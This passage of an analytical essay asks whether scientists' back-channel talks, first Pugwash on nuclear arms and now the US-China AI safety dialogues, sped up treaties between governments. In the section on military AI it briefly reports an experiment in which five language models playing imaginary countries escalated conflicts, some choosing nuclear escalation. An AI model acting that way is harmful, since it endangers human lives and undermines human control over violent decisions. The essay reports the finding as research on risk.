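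To make this argument, the Americans had to treat deterrence as worth protecting, a position far from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's call to renounce war. Some Japanese participants felt that relying on nuclear weapons to keep the peace betrayed the manifesto.

### How much credit Pugwash deserves

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the strongest case that the activists changed policy, drawing on interviews and Soviet archives. Many observers think their effect was negligible. Physics Today's review calls Evangelista's argument powerful and notes that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

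Evangelista found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred openly pro-communist peace groups to Pugwash, but Khrushchev overruled it after Leo Szilard persuaded him that Pugwash was useful. Because the Soviet state was so centralised, persuading its leader could be enough to get an idea past such opposition.

Kraft and Sachse note that the leading Soviet participants had direct links to the Kremlin. Delegates whom the Kremlin trusted could also take Western ideas back to it, which partly answers the objection that the Soviet state picked and briefed them.

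Suspicion in the West did more to limit what Pugwash could achieve. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed it as a communist front. The historian Paul Rubinson, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, describes continued pressure from the White House. In 1964 President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the president's usual greeting to the conference. The American physicist Bernard Feld wrote that at the next year's meeting he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt the US government was testing the group.

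Krige doubts that Western participants were very independent. He argues that Jerome Wiesner, for example, didn't need instructions because he could be relied on to present the views that officials in Washington were already discussing. If Krige is right, Pugwash often passed on governments' views rather than changing them. That could still bring a treaty closer, since each side needs to know what the other might accept, but the scientists would deserve less of the credit.

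Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Rotblat was the main historian of Pugwash until the 1990s. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) wrote that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small nuclear deterrent while it disarmed. It pointed to similarities between ideas at its conferences and in the official talks, but Pugwash and the negotiators were discussing the same problem and could have reached the same ideas separately. One of Evangelista's most useful documents from the Soviet archives is a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was asking the government to keep supporting the group and so had a reason to exaggerate.

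More recent historians have used a much wider range of archives, but they have concentrated on how Pugwash worked in each country. In his commentary on Kraft and Sachse's volume, Evangelista complains that many chapters contain curiously little about Pugwash's effect on war and peace. Kraft and colleagues explain that this effect is so difficult to judge because many of the records are still secret and the talks were informal. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have changed policy directly.

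*Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) takes the more sceptical view that most politicians listen when scientists tell them what they already want to hear. The test ban fits this view well, since Khrushchev adopted the black boxes when they let him offer few inspections and dropped them when a simpler deal became available.

Evangelista believes Pugwash was influential but does not accept that it was an epistemic community. Its members wanted governments to treat their judgement as authoritative, but experts of equal standing disagreed. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior scientists on the Manhattan Project, took opposite sides on the test ban and missile defence. A government could usually find a distinguished physicist to support the policy it preferred.

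### China's long absence

The nuclear precedent offers little evidence about agreements with China, because Chinese scientists were absent from Pugwash for most of it. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first meeting in 1957 and three more by the end of 1960. Evangelista, in a commentary in Kraft and Sachse's volume, writes that Chinese scientists stopped taking part after the Moscow conference of 1960, but Krige dates their withdrawal to 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test. They did not return until 1985.

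The historian Gordon Barrett argues that the Chinese government used Pugwash to hide its nuclear ambitions and improve its image abroad. Krige finds this too hostile. He objects that other countries had their own strategies, and that Barrett gives no evidence that the other participants were fooled.

Personal ties between scientists did not bring China into either treaty. China refused to sign the 1963 treaty, which would have hindered its own bomb programme, and the 1972 treaty was between the United States and the Soviet Union alone. But Zhou kept in touch with foreign colleagues after his government withdrew and sometimes acted as a go-between, and Barrett thinks such contacts helped to prevent or settle conflicts involving China.

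### Eight years, thirteen years, seventeen years

The third major treaty of the period was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Some historians credit Pugwash with ideas that helped to shape it. The intervals are as follows:

| Treaty | Signed | Time since the Russell-Einstein Manifesto (July 1955) | Time since the first Pugwash meeting (July 1957) |
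|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 8 years | 6 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 13 years | 11 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | Almost 17 years | Almost 15 years |

These figures cannot show whether Pugwash saved time, because they cannot be compared with a Cold War in which Pugwash did not exist. Without it, the test ban might have taken until 1970, or the missile crisis might have produced the same treaty in the same month. Carola Sachse suggests that the test ban talks might have made more progress if Pugwash had met in Moscow in April 1960, as planned, instead of postponing the conference until later that year, but this cannot be checked either.

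The starting point is also arbitrary. The treaty on missile defences came 17 years after the manifesto but only eight years after the Udaipur paper. The table includes only agreements that governments eventually signed. They did not sign a complete test ban until 1996, 41 years after the manifesto, and it has still not come into force. The scientists may have contributed to these agreements, but agreement was still slow despite years of private meetings.

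## Can talks between AI scientists bring agreements sooner?

They might, but there is little evidence that they have yet. Since 2023 the US and Chinese governments have twice started official talks on AI. Their leaders agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons and, according to the US, agreed in 2026 that people should also control major military operations. Neither agreement is a treaty or includes any verification. IDAIS participants have presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, but there is no public evidence that this changed what either government did.

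### What the two governments have done

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not issue a joint statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this agreement as a result of the Geneva talks.

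The Americans gave up little in the agreement, because they had already made the same promise on their own in 2022. The agreement is also narrow, because it covers the decision to launch but not the AI systems that might be used to warn a president of incoming enemy missiles. A false warning could lead a human to make a terrible decision.

The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until Donald Trump, Biden's successor, visited China in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to stop powerful AI models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. He and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI on 20 September, during trade talks in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says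 US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The White House announced a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. By mid-November the governments still had not said who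 would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and neither seems to have reported a meeting since. But Trump and Xi met at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation.

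The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in two ways, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" may begin without a human. A ship's defences that shoot down a missile automatically would violate the first version but probably not the second.

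The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese account does not mention these either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

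### From warning to talks

| Event | Date | Time since the CAIS statement (May 2023) | Time since the first IDAIS meeting (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IDAIS meeting | October 2023 | Almost 5 months | – |
| Official talks in Geneva | May 2024 | Over 11 months | 7 months |
| Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Over 17 months | 13 months |
| Official dialogue in New York | September 2026 | Almost 40 months | 35 months |

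The 17 months in this table and the eight years between the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the test ban are not comparable. The test ban was a binding treaty, and each side could check from afar whether the other was complying, while the 2024 agreement was a nonbinding statement by two leaders. A government that broke it might face embarrassment, but other countries would have trouble finding out.

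A dialogue commits governments to even less, since they only promise to talk. The nearest nuclear equivalent to the 2024 Geneva talks on AI is the official meeting of experts held there in 1958, three years after the manifesto and five years before the first treaty. The AI talks began much sooner after the scientists' warning, but then stopped for more than two years.

### What the scientists contributed

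The timing of the US-China talks is only weak evidence that IDAIS helped bring them about. A few weeks after the first IDAIS meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, and the Geneva talks took place two months after the scientists proposed their red lines in Beijing. But officials prepare summits long in advance, and other events also encouraged talks. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, for example, and both the American and Chinese governments attended.

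A better test is whether governments adopted an idea that they would probably not have had without the scientists. The nuclear agreement fails this test, because human control over nuclear launches was not one of the Beijing red lines and American officials already had the idea. An older track-two dialogue is more likely to have influenced the agreement. The Brookings Institution (an American think tank) and a security centre at Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI since 2019, but there is no public evidence that their talks led to the agreement.

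The incident channel comes closer. The IDAIS participants in Venice had asked countries to cooperate on reporting incidents. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed ways for China and the United States to communicate about them, and four months later the governments announced a channel. But Washington and Moscow have had a crisis hotline since 1963, so officials could easily have thought of the channel themselves.

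It is easier to trace the participants in these talks than the influence of their ideas. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the IDAIS statements, urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has led an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, also took part in IDAIS. Fu, Xue and Andrew Yao, one of the IDAIS convenors, were all involved in the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes.

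This is the clearest link between IDAIS and a Chinese institution, but it does not show that IDAIS led to the association's creation. China had its own reason to want one. Britain and the United States had founded safety institutes in 2023, and an international network of such institutes had met without China in November 2024. Fu and Xue also had close ties to the government before they joined IDAIS, which may be why the organisers invited them. Krige's doubt about the independence of Pugwash's Western participants applies to Fu and Xue too.

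The organisers' own accounts show that the scientists met senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but not what the officials did afterwards. The Chinese statements about the talks of September and November 2026 do not mention IDAIS. This lack of evidence should not count heavily against IDAIS, though, because some of the best evidence about Pugwash came from Soviet archives that historians could not read until decades later.

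### Advice for the organisers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two guides to running dialogues of this kind. Guest, Aird and Heide wrote the first, *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), in the month that IDAIS began. The guide is optimistic about such meetings, but Fynn Heide went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

The guide recommends inviting mainly people with a technical background and no official representatives. Participants from third countries would make the meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. A neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland would help, as would funding that neither side sees as partisan. Translators and shared glossaries can prevent misunderstandings. Inviting the same people each time builds stronger friendships, while inviting new ones spreads the contacts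 more widely, and the guide leaves that balance to the organisers.

In their guide, Guest and colleagues recommend confidentiality like that of Pugwash, and want participants to work on a problem together instead of negotiating. But they also suggest publishing a summary of the discussion. Developers in each country may avoid costly precautions if they think their rivals will not take them. A joint text shows each side that experts in the other country are worried too.

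The guide also warns that a badly run dialogue could do harm:

- Participants may go home more excited about powerful AI than worried about it.
- Critics may accuse them of helping an adversary, which could damage their careers and make other people less willing to listen to them.
- Officials may resent what looks like private foreign policy.
- Scientists may give away technical knowledge.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) divide the last danger into two kinds of leak. One reveals how to build more capable systems. Safety work can leak this knowledge because some methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves both safety and usefulness. The other kind of leak reveals what a country can already do. If a scientist mentioned that the AI running a power grid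 was easy to fool, a rival would know where to attack.

They think scientists can still discuss a great deal with little risk of either leak. Their suggested topics include testing models before release, outside audits, red lines, how an AI accident could become a catastrophe, and how to detect when a system behaves abnormally. The IDAIS statements are mostly about these topics.

Guest and colleagues also suggest that talks avoid military uses of AI, because people tend to see one country's gain in security as another's loss. This is sensible if the aim is to build trust, but military control is the only area in which American and Chinese leaders are said to have agreed on anything specific. A dialogue that leaves it out may therefore have little to offer where governments are closest to agreement.

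Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, recommend nearly the opposite. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they call for AI researchers to take a leading role in controlling military AI. They cite an experiment in which five language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Diplomats cannot write good rules for such systems without people who understand why they behave this way. The two recommendations are compatible if separate meetings do the different jobs, and Guest and colleagues accept that dialogues on other risks could be useful.

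### Is AI harder to control than the bomb?

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the main objections to the comparison. These are that AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

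Private ownership of AI matters because an agreement works only if governments can carry it out. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could dismantle them. An American president who agreed to red lines for AI would need a way to make companies respect them, and Trump opposes strong regulation. China may find enforcement easier, since Guest and colleagues judge that its government has more influence over its companies and universities.

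Verification is probably the greatest obstacle. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. No instrument can check an AI model this way, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet prove to everyone's satisfaction that a model is harmless. A promise to keep humans in control is even harder to check, because an army could remove the human with a software update, or give an officer only five seconds to approve each of the machine's recommendations.

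The chips that run AI are easier to count. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as a physical ingredient that governments can track, like the uranium and plutonium in bombs. Counting chips would show how much computing power a country had, but not how the country was using it.

Chips are also a source of conflict, and the United States tightened its limits on China's access to them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Hatz cites as a warning the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. One researcher thinks the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has a similar worry about AI, saying China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", according to aisafetychina.

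Nuclear cooperation also carried a risk of leaks. Hatz cites a study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple safety measures were easy to share, but complex ones required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Tools for checking advanced AI may well be complex enough to carry the same risk.

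Fujimoto and Benz note that AI could change a great deal while diplomats are still negotiating. They accept that it may be too early for arms control and see a role for smaller steps, such as sharing information about military AI. Rules about behaviour, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, should last longer than rules about particular models.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. If a method worked for bombs because inspectors could measure neutrons, it is useful to know that inspectors have nothing equivalent to measure in AI.

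Some of the differences also favour earlier agreement on AI. Scientists from the rival countries began meeting before anyone had built the AI systems they feared most, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs when Pugwash first met. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement between two of them would cover much of the danger.

The United States and China also both fear what criminals and terrorists could do with AI. A similar shared interest helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. But Bessent also says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. If the Americans think that China's own models are the problem, a discussion of misuse could become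 an argument about whether Chinese companies may release them.

Scientists could probably help most with the incident channel. Both governments have said they want it, but they have not settled what should trigger a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao has suggested that the two countries agree on terms and practise responding to imaginary incidents. Scientists could do both without revealing how to build a more powerful model.
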